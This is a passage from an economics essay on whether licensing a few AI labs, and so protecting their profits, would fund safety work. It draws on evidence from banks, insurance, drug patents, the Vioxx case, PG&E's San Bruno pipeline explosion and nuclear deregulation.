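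A licence deters risk-taking least when its holder is already in trouble. Hellmann and colleagues cite research on "gambling on resurrection", in which a nearly insolvent bank takes a huge risk because its owners have nothing left to lose if it fails. A licensed lab that had fallen far behind could be in a similar position. Its licence would be valuable only if it caught up, and a reckless release might be its best chance of doing so. A cap could reduce this danger if the third-placed lab still had a good business (the base stake in the racing models), but not if customers left for the leader.

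### Harm greater than the lab is worth

A lab can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a lab's only asset is a licence worth $70 billion, and a release carries a 5% chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage and put the lab out of business. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the lab counts only its own expected loss of $3.5 billion. It would therefore reject the release if it stood to gain $2 billion, but go ahead if it stood to gain $4 billion.

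The lab also has no financial reason to limit the damage from an accident that would end the company anyway. It would lose as much in a $100 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one. Charter value therefore gives it a reason to make ruinous accidents less likely, but not less damaging. Emergency shutdown systems, for instance, would pay off for the lab only if they kept an accident small enough for the company to survive.

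The prospect of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab still deters each one, because each would lose its own future profits. But those profits are less certain if a rival's model might cause the same catastrophe. If there is a 20% chance that a rival ends the industry first, a licence otherwise worth $50 billion is worth $40 billion, which is exactly the threshold in the first example. Reckless rivals therefore make caution less worthwhile even for a lab that would prefer to be careful. Small-town banks faced less of this problem, because one could fail without closing every bank in the country.

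Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it doesn't have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Trout examined whether frontier AI companies are in that position, using a liability of $20 billion as the test. That is roughly the most a single company can insure commercially by combining several policies. The company figures date from the first half of 2025, and the results fall into three groups:

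| Company | Could it pay $20 billion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Almost certainly | Net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Unclear | Both might raise the money, unless the accident frightened investors away |
| Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere | Probably not | Low revenues, and assets that are mostly ideas and staff |

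A lab can have a high valuation and still be unable to compensate the people it harms. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before, so it would have needed new money to compensate victims. If investors had instead tried to sell their shares, the company might have gone bankrupt without compensating victims in full. Charter value has the same weakness, because it consists of expected profits, which the state can take away from a lab but can't give to the people the lab has harmed.

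Existing insurance would not adequately cover an AI catastrophe. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reports that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that their limits on single claims are far too low for a catastrophe. Trout proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. Insurance normally makes people less careful, because somebody else pays for their losses. A specialised insurer could counter this by inspecting the labs, charging dangerous ones more, and paying for safety research that no single lab would fund. Joint ownership would also give each lab a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

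A small group of licensed labs could probably set up such an insurer more easily than a crowded industry could. But compulsory insurance doesn't require a cap on the number of labs, and it would exclude companies that nobody was willing to insure, however many licences were available. The premiums could also reduce the labs' charter value, as capital requirements can for banks. Even a full $20 billion of cover would pay for only 2% of a trillion-dollar accident.

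## Patented drugs and whether protected profits fund safety research

Protected profits could also pay for safety work directly. The drug industry is the obvious place to look for evidence, because patents shield its products from copying and companies say they need the profits to pay for research. People who defend drug patents this way often conflate the claim that companies do research because they expect protected profits if it succeeds with the claim that profits from current drugs pay for research on new ones.

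Expected profits can lead even a company that has never sold anything to do research, since investors will fund the work in return for a share of those profits. Profits already earned matter only if outside money is scarce or costs more than the company's own.

A capped AI licence would also differ from a patent because the state would give it to one of a few chosen companies, whatever that company discovered afterwards. Patent profits reward research because a patent goes to whoever makes a discovery.

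### How much research expected profits attract

A large market attracts research, but a good new drug also creates a large market, so it is hard to tell which caused the other. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) addresses this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs taken by young people shrank and the market for those taken by middle-aged people grew, for reasons unrelated to science.

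They found that a 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs of that type. The number of new drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold in the United States rose by 4% to 6%. These percentages are large because the potential market reflects only the number of likely patients and their incomes, and a 1% rise in it went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales. The number of new drugs therefore grew roughly in proportion to sales.

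Companies also seem to have planned far ahead. Approvals of drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to market size around the time of approval and five years later, although research on these drugs typically began 10 to 15 years before approval. This supports the claim about expected profits, because the companies were responding to sales they had not yet made.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response in worldwide sales data. They estimate that 10% more revenue leads to only about 2.3% more new drugs. That is an average across classes of disease, and their preferred estimate falls to about 1% when they assume that every class responds equally. At the average response, one extra drug requires $2.5 billion of additional revenue over its lifetime, equivalent to $203 million a year for 20 years. They consider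 this plausible because a new drug costs roughly $800 million to $1 billion to develop, and making and selling it takes about half the revenue.

Estimates of policy effects vary even more. *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D*, a study by the think tank FREOPP, calculates that the first round of Medicare's price negotiations will save $18.6 billion through 2033 and result in 0.62 fewer new drugs. At $2.5 billion per drug, the same money would have paid for about seven.

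Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for a cap on AI labs. In the invented example of five labs under open entry and three under a cap, each lab's earnings before fixed costs rose from $5.5 billion to $12 billion a year. Much of that gain was business that the two missing labs would have had, so the industry's total earnings rose by only 31%, from $27.5 billion to $36 billion. The industry would produce about 6% more research if AI research responded to revenue as drug research does in Dubois and colleagues' estimate, and 31% more if it responded in proportion, as Acemoglu and Linn found.

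Both figures assume that anyone can compete for the larger market, which a cap would prevent. In Acemoglu and Linn's theoretical model, the company that already sells the best drug does no research. A better drug would mostly replace profits it already earns, whereas for an outsider all the profits would be new. Real market leaders do plenty of research, so the model's result is too extreme, but much of a patent system's effect does come from encouraging outsiders to challenge them.

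### What drug companies did with a windfall

Suppose a research project costs $100 million and will be worth $112 million in a year. A company that could earn 8% on its money elsewhere will do the project if it has the cash, because $112 million is more than the $108 million it would have otherwise. A company without the cash will also do it if it can borrow at 8%. But if outsiders charge 15%, only a company with its own cash will go ahead.

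Outside investors may charge more because they know less than the company about whether the research will work, and because they can't be sure managers will spend the money well. Drug research is especially hard to finance because about ten years pass between discovery and approval, only about one candidate in ten succeeds, and drug companies own few physical assets that a lender could seize (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2022, *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*).

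These costs can affect a company long before it runs out of money. If a risky project fails, the company may have to raise more money from investors on bad terms, so it holds extra cash and prefers safer projects. A windfall makes it less likely that the company will have to raise money on bad terms, so it can take more risk.

Krieger and colleagues tested this using the expansion of Medicare to cover prescription drugs, which Congress passed in 2003. The law raised sales of drugs that older people take, but a company gained much more if its patents on those drugs still had years to run. For example, two companies might each sell one drug mainly to older people and another mainly to younger people, and each might have one patent that will soon expire and one with years left. The company whose longer-lasting patent covers the older people's drug gets the larger windfall, though the two have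 similar products and similar research opportunities.

Among 270 companies, those with larger windfalls started developing more new drugs. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to the windfall led to 11% more drug candidates. The growth came from drugs that were chemically unlike earlier ones, rather than from near-copies. The companies also developed more drugs for children and young adults, whose demand the Medicare expansion had not changed, so new demand alone does not explain the growth.

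The response was strong among companies that held little cash before the law. Companies with plenty of cash showed no statistically significant response, although the difference between the two groups was not always significant. This is good evidence that cash already earned, or about to arrive, can pay for research that would not otherwise happen. It also suggests that the effect is small for companies that already have plenty of cash.

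### Whether frontier labs need the money

Frontier labs don't look short of outside finance. OpenAI arranged a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $13 billion that September. A $200 million safety programme would have cost 0.5% of OpenAI's full round. Alphabet and Meta can fund AI with money from their other businesses, so they resemble the drug companies that already had plenty of cash.

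But even a lab that can raise a lot of money has to keep returning to investors if it spends more than it earns. Investors can see its revenue and its models' test scores far more easily than they can see how well it protects its weights. If it holds back a finished model for three months, its revenue may disappoint them just before it next raises money. A lab with large profits could wait without having to persuade investors. The argument that protected profits fund safety is therefore stronger for delaying releases than for paying safety researchers.

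A similar problem can arise inside a rich company. Krieger and colleagues point out that the head of a research division may avoid risky projects because, if one fails, she will have to ask headquarters for more money. The head of a lab's safety team also has to ask for computing power, and the lab's product teams want the same chips. Higher company profits wouldn't necessarily improve her chances of getting them.

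Even a lab that needed the cash would not necessarily spend it on safety. The unusual drugs in the study were about 24% less likely to win approval for each standard deviation of novelty, but their patents were worth about 10% more. So the windfall paid for research that was risky but, on average, good for shareholders. A lab in the same position might fund an ambitious new training method, or safety research that could lead to a better product. The drug data don't show whether managers with a windfall also fund work that mainly benefits others.

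### Quick research and slow research

Patents also affect companies' choice of research. In the United States a patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies file before they test a drug in people. The longer the tests take, the less time they have to sell the drug under patent.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives the example of two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A private company paid for a 3-year trial in patients with advanced cancer. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early cancer, who live much longer.

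Suppose either treatment would earn $1 billion a year while its patent lasted and nothing afterwards, and that the company files just before the trial and discounts future profits at 10% a year. The 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, worth about $6 billion at the time of filing. The 18-year trial leaves two years, worth about $0.3 billion. If the patent term began when sales did, and both treatments got 17 years, the slow one would be worth about $1.4 billion. Waiting therefore cuts its value to roughly a quarter of the quick one's, and the shorter protection cuts that to about a fifth.

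Between 1973 and 2011, researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread and about 6,000 for patients whose cancer had not. They ran only about 500 trials on preventing cancer.

There might be less slow research because it is harder or less useful to patients. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemia and other blood cancers, where regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. These cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and they showed no shortage of research on patients who live longer. Long delays also discouraged private trials more than public ones, which suggests that companies were doing less slow research than would be best for society. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer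 in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

They can't say how much of this comes from patents and how much from companies' general impatience, and the difference matters for AI. A long-lasting licence would avoid the patent problem, because it wouldn't run out while a lab worked on a slow research project. But the lab would still discount distant benefits. If it expected competition from foreign models to eliminate its protected profits within five years, it would have little commercial reason to start a ten-year project on how models come to have goals their makers did not intend.

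A good short-term measure of progress would help, as blood counts did in leukaemia. Doctors had reason to trust that patients whose blood counts improved would live longer, but nobody has shown that a model that passes today's alignment tests will remain safe when it is much more capable. If a lab could earn money by improving its test scores, it might do so without making its models safer.

The public has paid for much of the slow work in medicine. All six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied either on short-term measures or on publicly funded trials. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for companies to avoid exploratory work. Unusual drug candidates are more likely to inspire later successful drugs, but somebody else often benefits, and small improvements are easier to evaluate. Basic alignment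 research probably has both problems, and higher profits would not solve either of them.

### Six more months for testing drugs in children

The closest precedent for buying safety research with protected profits comes from children's medicine in the United States. Historically, only about a quarter of the drugs sold there had enough data for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve instructions for their use in children. Doctors prescribed the rest anyway and guessed at the dose. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data, but few did. In 1997 Congress offered them longer protection from competition in return.

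The programme, called pediatric exclusivity, works as follows:

1. The FDA sends the company a written request that describes the studies it wants and sets a deadline.
2. The company decides whether to accept.
3. If it accepts, it runs the trials and sends the FDA its reports.
4. If the FDA accepts the reports, it adds six months to the drug's remaining protection.

The law, as published on GovInfo, extends a five-year period of exclusivity, for example, to five years and six months. To qualify, the company has to finish the studies within the agreed time. According to the FDA, earlier letters and meetings about possible trials don't count as a written request, so a company can't claim the reward for research of its own choosing.

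*Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) estimated what companies spent on pediatric trials of nine drugs and earned from the resulting exclusivity. The median cost of meeting an FDA request for trials was $12.3 million. The median net return, after tax and trial costs, was $134.3 million. Net returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million on a treatment for bacterial infections to a gain of $507.9 million on one for acid reflux.

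The returns were so large because six extra months of protection are worth more for a drug that sells more, regardless of what its trials cost or find. Five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 22% of all drugs in the programme in those years, so the typical return across the programme was probably lower. Li and colleagues calculated that three months would have been enough to make eight of the nine profitable, but they worried that a shorter extension would discourage trials of less profitable drugs, including some that are very important for children.

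The trials produced information that companies had not produced on their own. Of the 59 drugs that went through the programme from 2002 to 2004, 20 had important label changes. Twelve turned out not to work in children, nine had new safety information and five needed different doses. Some drugs fell into more than one group.

One of the nine drugs treated depression and anxiety. Its trials failed to show that it worked in children, and its label gained a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but the company still made a net gain of about $242 million. Most of the evidence behind the FDA's warning on antidepressants for young people came from trials that companies had run to earn this reward. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that objects to the programme's cost, notes that the reward is unusual because companies get it regardless of what the research finds (KEI, 2023).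 This helps safety research, because a company that earned the extension only for favourable results would have a reason to avoid looking for unfavourable ones.

A bad result can still hurt a company by reducing sales or bringing lawsuits, and Li and colleagues didn't count those losses. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, the extension is worth $140 million, and the trial has a 20% chance of a finding that would damage the drug's other sales. The company gains on average if that damage is less than $650 million. Without the extension, it would have to expect some other commercial benefit from the trial to cover the $10 million.

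### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck introduced in 1999, shows how a patent holder may respond to evidence that a profitable drug could be harmful. In 2000 Merck published a trial of about 8,000 patients comparing Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients taking Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, not because Vioxx harmed it. Some researchers found this explanation plausible, but the trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group.

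Merck kept promoting the drug, and its label did not describe the heart findings until April 2002. In 2003 Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after another Merck trial, on preventing growths in the colon, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo. The next year, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that the 2000 article had left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, and that at least two of its authors had known about them well before publication.

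High profits gave Merck a reason to prevent harm from Vioxx, but also a reason to avoid warning about it. The company had a lot to lose if the drug harmed people, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate, to settle lawsuits. But that loss was years away and uncertain, while a clear warning would have cut sales immediately. A licensed lab that found a worrying but ambiguous result in its best-selling model would face a similar choice.

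Vioxx is weaker evidence against protection from rivals than it may seem, because its patent didn't protect it from Celebrex, a similar painkiller that had reached the market a few months earlier. A patent stops other companies from copying a drug, but not from selling a different one for the same illness. Merck may have feared that a warning would send patients to Celebrex. The case shows that valuable sales can make a company reluctant to accept bad news, but not whether Merck would have been franker without a rival.

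### Studies promised after approval

Drug companies often promise to study a drug further after it goes on sale. By then the company already has approval to sell it, and the study will cost money and may reveal a problem. As of September 2005, by the FDA's count, companies had not started 65% of the 1,231 studies they still owed on drugs. Many of these studies were not yet behind schedule, but the FDA had little power to make companies hurry.

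In 2007, after Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies of drugs already on sale and to fine companies that failed to do them. The law capped fines at $10 million in a single proceeding, an amount Vioxx had earned in a day and a half. Steven Woloshin and colleagues reviewed 614 studies that the FDA had required, or companies had promised, in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth.

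That is a better record than critics of the industry might expect, but still a poor way to learn about dangers to people already taking a drug. The trials in children had a big advantage, because a company got its six extra months of exclusivity only after the FDA had accepted the reports. An AI lab that received a valuable licence in return for promising future alignment research would be more like a drug company with an approved drug and a study still to do.

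### What a safety duty adds

The drug evidence suggests that protected profits with no safety duty attached fund more research, especially at companies that lack cash. Companies choose research they expect to be profitable, and they favor work that pays off soon. They spend some of the money on safety when it helps a product win approval or customers, or keeps the company out of court. Before 1997, trials in children offered too few of these benefits to attract much investment, even from companies with billion-dollar drugs.

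Requiring trials in return for extra protection directed some of the profits to research, but at a high price. Li and colleagues' figures for the nine drugs add up to about $1.6 billion after tax from the extra protection. The companies spent about $127 million of that, or eight cents of each extra dollar, on the trials Congress wanted. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation, reported on researchers who suggested paying a fixed amount for each completed study instead. They also thought that direct government funding might cost consumers less in the long run.

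A government can also require the research without offering longer protection. The Institute of Medicine describes the current American policy as a pair of laws, one that rewards studies in children and one that requires them in specific situations. A company with a profitable drug can afford to comply, and refusing could put the drug's approval at risk. Protected profits help pay for the required studies, but an AI lab that can raise billions of dollars from investors could afford most safety studies without them. Utilities differ because they can often recover approved safety costs from their customers.

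Under either law, someone has to know which study to ask for. The FDA could tell a company how to test a blood-pressure drug in children because doctors had run such trials for decades and knew how to judge them. A regulator could probably write a similar request for some AI safety work, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It would struggle to write one for research on whether a highly capable model will keep following its makers' intentions, because experts don't agree on what a successful result would look like. If safety studies earned labs longer protection, labs would have the most reason to do the studies a regulator already knew how to check.

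## Utilities and safety spending under regulated prices

A gas or electricity company usually has a local monopoly, so a regulator controls its prices. Those prices normally cover the cost of safety work the regulator has approved. A government that licensed only a few AI labs might want to control their prices too. Whether that led to more safety work would depend a good deal on how the regulator calculated those prices.

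### Why a utility may prefer new pipes to inspectors

The traditional American method is rate-of-return regulation, also known as cost-of-service regulation. The utility recovers its running costs and earns a set return on capital such as pipes and power stations. Its allowed revenue for a year is

R = O + D + sB.

Here O is running costs and D is depreciation, the part of the capital's cost that customers pay back that year. B is the approved capital they have not yet paid back, which regulators call the rate base, and s is the allowed return on it. If investors could earn k elsewhere at similar risk, the utility's profit above a normal return is (s − k)B. Running costs don't appear in that expression because the utility recovers them, including what it spends on staff, but earns nothing extra on them.

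Suppose the regulator allows a return of 10% and investors could earn 8% elsewhere. A utility wants to stop leaks on an old gas pipeline. It can spend $100 million on a new pipe that lasts 40 years, or keep the old one and spend $5 million a year on inspectors and repairs. Both options prevent the same number of leaks. In the first year, the new pipe costs customers $12.5 million ($2.5 million in depreciation and a $10 million return), while inspectors and repairs would cost them $5 million. But the new pipe gives shareholders $2 million more that year than they could have earned elsewhere, and about $41 million more over its life. They gain nothing from spending on inspectors and repairs, so the utility replaces the pipe.

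Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this bias toward capital in 1962, and economists now call it the Averch–Johnson effect. The bias can still lead a utility to prevent accidents by replacing a pipeline or building a new control room, but it discourages safety work that never enters the rate base, such as checking old records, training repair crews or looking for leaks. It also depends on the regulator allowing a generous return. If the allowed return were 7%, the new pipe would cost shareholders $1 million in its first year, and the utility would rather hire the inspectors.

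Rate-of-return regulation also reduces the penalty for running equipment badly. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, explain that a utility with an unreliable nuclear reactor could run its more expensive power stations instead and charge customers for the difference. Regulators could refuse to let utilities pass on these costs but rarely did. They found it hard to tell bad management from bad luck, and they didn't want to seem to be pushing a nuclear operator to take risks.

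### What a price cap changes

Under a price cap, the regulator fixes the price for several years, and the company keeps whatever it saves until the next review. This gives the company a reason to cut waste, but it can also save money by cutting safety work.

Suppose a price fixed for four years includes $20 million a year for inspecting pipelines. If the company spends $14 million a year from the start, it will have kept $24 million by the next review. It makes the same profit whether it found a cheaper way to inspect every pipe or inspected fewer pipes. A cut that begins in the final year is worth only $6 million, so the incentive to cut is strongest soon after a review.

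A cap can also reverse the Averch–Johnson effect. If the company builds the $100 million pipe a year into the cap, it may wait three years for its prices to reflect the investment, while financing the pipe costs about $8 million a year. It can avoid most of that cost by building just before the next review. If the regulator already counted the pipe when setting the price, the company would also collect a return on it before building it.

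The two systems overlap in practice. A regulator may set a price based on the utility's costs and then leave it in place for years, during which the utility has much the same incentives as under a cap. California's largest gas pipeline disaster of recent decades happened under an arrangement like this.

### The San Bruno explosion

On the evening of September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a regulated monopoly, ruptured under a neighbourhood of San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion left a crater 72 feet long and threw a 3,000-pound section of pipe about 100 feet. The fire burned for more than an hour and a half before the gas stopped flowing. Eight people died, 58 were injured, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. Wetzell (2015), the administrative law judge in the case, gives these details in *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Alleged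 Violations by Pacific Gas and Electric*.

PG&E installed the pipe in 1956. Federal investigators traced the rupture to a partly welded seam in one of six short pieces of pipe and concluded that the defect would have been visible during installation. They thought PG&E might have prevented the accident by learning from earlier ones in 1981 and 2008. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), an office that argues for customers before the California Public Utilities Commission, relied on these findings when it asked the Commission to hold PG&E responsible for decades of mismanagement.

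PG&E accepted responsibility for the faulty installation. But its lawyer argued that once the pipe was in the ground, a reasonable operator would not have prevented the explosion either. The company said its later practices were in line with the industry's.

The strongest evidence against this defence is how PG&E inspected its pipelines. It checked most of them for corrosion from the outside, which the rules allowed and which in many cases cost far less than sending an instrument through the pipe. According to the Division of Ratepayer Advocates, PG&E's opponent in the case, the company later admitted that an internal inspection would have revealed the defects in the San Bruno line. If that account is right, PG&E chose a cheaper inspection that could not have found them.

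State and federal audits of PG&E's inspection programme had found no violations, but the auditors mostly read documents. A PG&E witness agreed that they did not dig up and examine pipelines.

### Whether PG&E had the money

The Commission's safety staff hired Overland Consulting, a firm that advises utility regulators, to audit PG&E's spending on gas pipeline safety. Gary Harpster, who managed the audit, defended its findings against PG&E's hired expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012). Their figures cover the company's gas transmission and storage business, which includes the large pipelines but not the small ones that run to homes.

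| | Overland | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average return on equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Revenue beyond what PG&E needed to earn its authorised return, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $479.5 million |
| Operations and maintenance spending compared with the allowance, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
| Capital spending compared with the allowance, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |

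PG&E's expert and the auditor agreed that the business was very profitable. The Commission had authorised a return on equity (a year's profit as a percentage of the shareholders' money) of between 10.6% and 11.4%. PG&E's expert estimated both a higher return on equity and a larger surplus than the auditor did.

PG&E could keep the surplus because settlements lasting several years set most of its prices. It also bore the losses when revenue fell short, as it did in 2003. A new settlement began returning 75% of any gas storage surplus to customers only in 2011.

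The experts disagreed about whether PG&E had spent less on its pipelines than its prices allowed for. On maintenance, the largest error Harpster found was that O'Loughlin had counted about $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion. Without that money, PG&E's spending in O'Loughlin's figures falls from $19 million above its allowance to about $3 million below it. Overland estimated a larger shortfall of $40 million, but that was only about 4% of the allowance over 14 years.

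The dispute over capital spending was mainly about what the allowance had been. The settlements set prices without always stating how much PG&E should invest, so both experts had to reconstruct the figure. Harpster (2012), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster Errata*, put it at $1,733 million, and O'Loughlin put it at $1,355 million. This $378 million difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between Harpster's estimate that PG&E underspent by $117 million and O'Loughlin's that it overspent by $262 million.

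Most of the difference came from 2008 to 2010. O'Loughlin extended figures based on PG&E's plans for 2005, and concluded that the company had spent 82% more than its allowance in those three years. Harpster objected that PG&E had signed a new settlement in 2007, when it had newer and larger plans. That objection is persuasive, though Harpster was a witness for the staff prosecuting PG&E. O'Loughlin's side did not concede the point. Brattle, the consultancy that prepared PG&E's evidence, wrote in its summary, *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, that spending equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts and that the audit was deficient.

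Most of the surplus came from higher revenue, not from cutting safety work. PG&E ran a very profitable side business storing gas for traders who bought it cheaply in late summer and wanted it back in winter. Overland calculated that storage brought in $368 million more than planned, but other revenue fell short, so total revenue exceeded the plan by $244 million. The other $191 million or so of the $435 million surplus came from costs that were lower than the prices assumed, and some of those savings were unrelated to safety.

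The source of the surplus matters little to the question of whether protected profits pay for safety, because PG&E had the money and could have spent more of it on inspecting or replacing pipes. Wetzell records that the staff also alleged, citing the audit, that PG&E could not identify any request for safety money that the Commission had refused. If so, the company was neither short of cash nor waiting for permission to raise prices.

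PG&E also invested less than the Averch–Johnson effect would predict. According to Overland's figures, the capital in its gas transmission and storage business from 1998 to 2010 was on average $62 million below the amount used to set its prices. An incentive to delay investment between price reviews could explain this, but so could poor management.

Overland itself blamed poor management in a second audit, which covered the small pipelines that deliver gas to homes. PG&E had left more than $50 million of its allowance for those pipelines unspent between 1999 and 2010, while earning more than its authorised return, according to the Associated Press' *Audit*. Overland cited weak leadership, training and record-keeping, and could not say exactly where the money had gone. PG&E disputed some of the findings. A company with secure profits can let such mismanagement continue for years, even if nobody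 decides to sacrifice safety for profit.

### The penalty

In a draft decision of March 2015, Wetzell found 32 violations, many of which had lasted for years. The following month the Commission ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*, $850 million of this was for safety improvements, $400 million for credits on customers' bills, $300 million for a fine and about $50 million for other safety measures.

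Most of the $850 million was for capital investment, which the Commission barred PG&E from adding to its rate base. Under the ordinary rules, the company could have added this spending and earned a return on rebuilding pipelines it had failed to maintain.

The penalty was about as large as PG&E's 2014 earnings. Even so, the Commission's president, Michael Picker, said the company was so big that it could shrug off financial penalties, and he raised the possibility of breaking it up (Knickmeyer (2015), *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*). Even a record penalty may not deter underspending. Suppose a utility saves $40 million on maintenance, and a $1.6 billion penalty is all it would lose in a disaster. On average, the utility comes out ahead unless the cut raises the chance of a disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points. A utility also has less reason to fear losing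 its charter value if its customers have no other supplier.

PG&E spent heavily on its pipelines after the explosion, but the money improved the pipes sooner than it changed how the company worked. Picker told the Commission that he still saw "a lot of unevenness" in PG&E's attention to safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015). In a later order, the Commission found that PG&E still seemed to lack a clear vision for its safety programmes (YubaNet, *PUC orders PG&E to implement recommendations to improve its safety culture*).

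San Bruno is a single case with no comparison group, so it can't show that a pipeline company facing competitors or different price rules would have been more careful. The American nuclear industry provides a better test, because about half of its reactors lost their regulated prices while the rest kept them.

### Reactors that had to earn their income

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition and encouraged utilities to sell their power stations. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent producers, which sold electricity at market prices. Unlike the utilities, these companies could not count on customers to cover their costs, and some policymakers feared that they would save money by neglecting safety.

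Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at sold and unsold reactors. Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at unsold ones. The drop of 0.3 at unsold reactors would be treated as the industry-wide trend, so only the remaining 0.2 would count as an effect of the sales. This method, known as difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the sales. That assumption is more plausible because state policy largely determined which reactors were sold, although sold reactors could still have differed from the rest. Hausman also adjusted for differences in reactor technology and size.

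Hausman used four main measures of safety:

- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that point to a malfunction
- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator
- workers' exposure to radiation

All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The individual estimates were imprecise because accidents are rare, but Hausman reports that the results held up under several versions of the analysis. Davis and Wolfram found a similar pattern for automatic emergency shutdowns. Their estimate was not quite statistically significant, but it was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5%.

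Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, rechecked the results for initiating events. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008, the effect was no longer statistically significant. This weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer, because half of the sales were complete by about 2001 and better management should have shown results before 2008.

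Hausman (2019) responded to Lei and Tsai's criticisms in *Comment*, in the same volume of the journal. Their result covers only one measure, so it doesn't change the findings on fires, enforcement and radiation, and they did not find that safety got worse. Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that reactors didn't become less safe on the available measures when they lost price protection, and weaker evidence that they became safer.

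Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor became much more expensive for its owner. A plant with two typical reactors produces about $120,000 of electricity an hour at the prices in Davis and Wolfram. Nearly all of that is profit, because fuel is cheap and the staff are paid whether or not the reactor runs. A fault that closes the plant for a week therefore costs its owner about $20 million in lost sales, on top of the repairs. A regulated utility could recover much of that loss from customers, but an independent producer could not.

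The independent owners did run their reactors more. Davis and Wolfram found that output rose by about 10%, mostly because shutdowns became shorter and less frequent. Lei and Tsai's criticism does not affect this result, and Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation*, confirmed it with more years of data. Output also rose substantially at PG&E's own Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California after regulators began in 1988 to pay the company a fixed amount for each unit of electricity from the plant.

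Higher output does not necessarily mean better safety. An owner who loses $120,000 an hour during a shutdown has a reason to prevent faults, but also a reason to keep running when a fault is suspected. If the safety regulator is likely to discover the fault and order a long closure, the owner does better to fix it early. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the power to order closures at every reactor, whoever owned it. Hausman warns that the results might not hold under weaker safety rules, or at a plant close to permanent closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect. None of the measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophe.

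Experience in other industries supports this caution. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001) examined what happened when governments loosened economic regulation, but not safety regulation, of American airlines and railways and Britain's nuclear industry. All three kept reasonable safety records overall, especially where safer operation was also more productive. But all three had problems, including financial pressure, job cuts, greater use of contractors and clashes between the safety cultures of merging companies.

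The nuclear sales are weak evidence about the effect of the number of competitors. They changed how reactors earned money but brought almost no new reactors into the industry. Ownership became more concentrated, with three companies controlling over a third of nuclear capacity, though Davis and Wolfram found that this explained very little of the rise in output. The independent owners earned large profits because nuclear fuel costs much less than coal or gas. This made them somewhat like holders of a scarce licence, since they had large profits to lose and lost some of them every hour a reactor was closed.

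### Applying this to AI labs

A cap on the number of labs would not by itself create any of these price systems. Licensed labs could set their own prices and decide how much of the profit to spend on safety. They would still compete with each other, so a lab, unlike PG&E, could lose customers to a rival after a visible failure.

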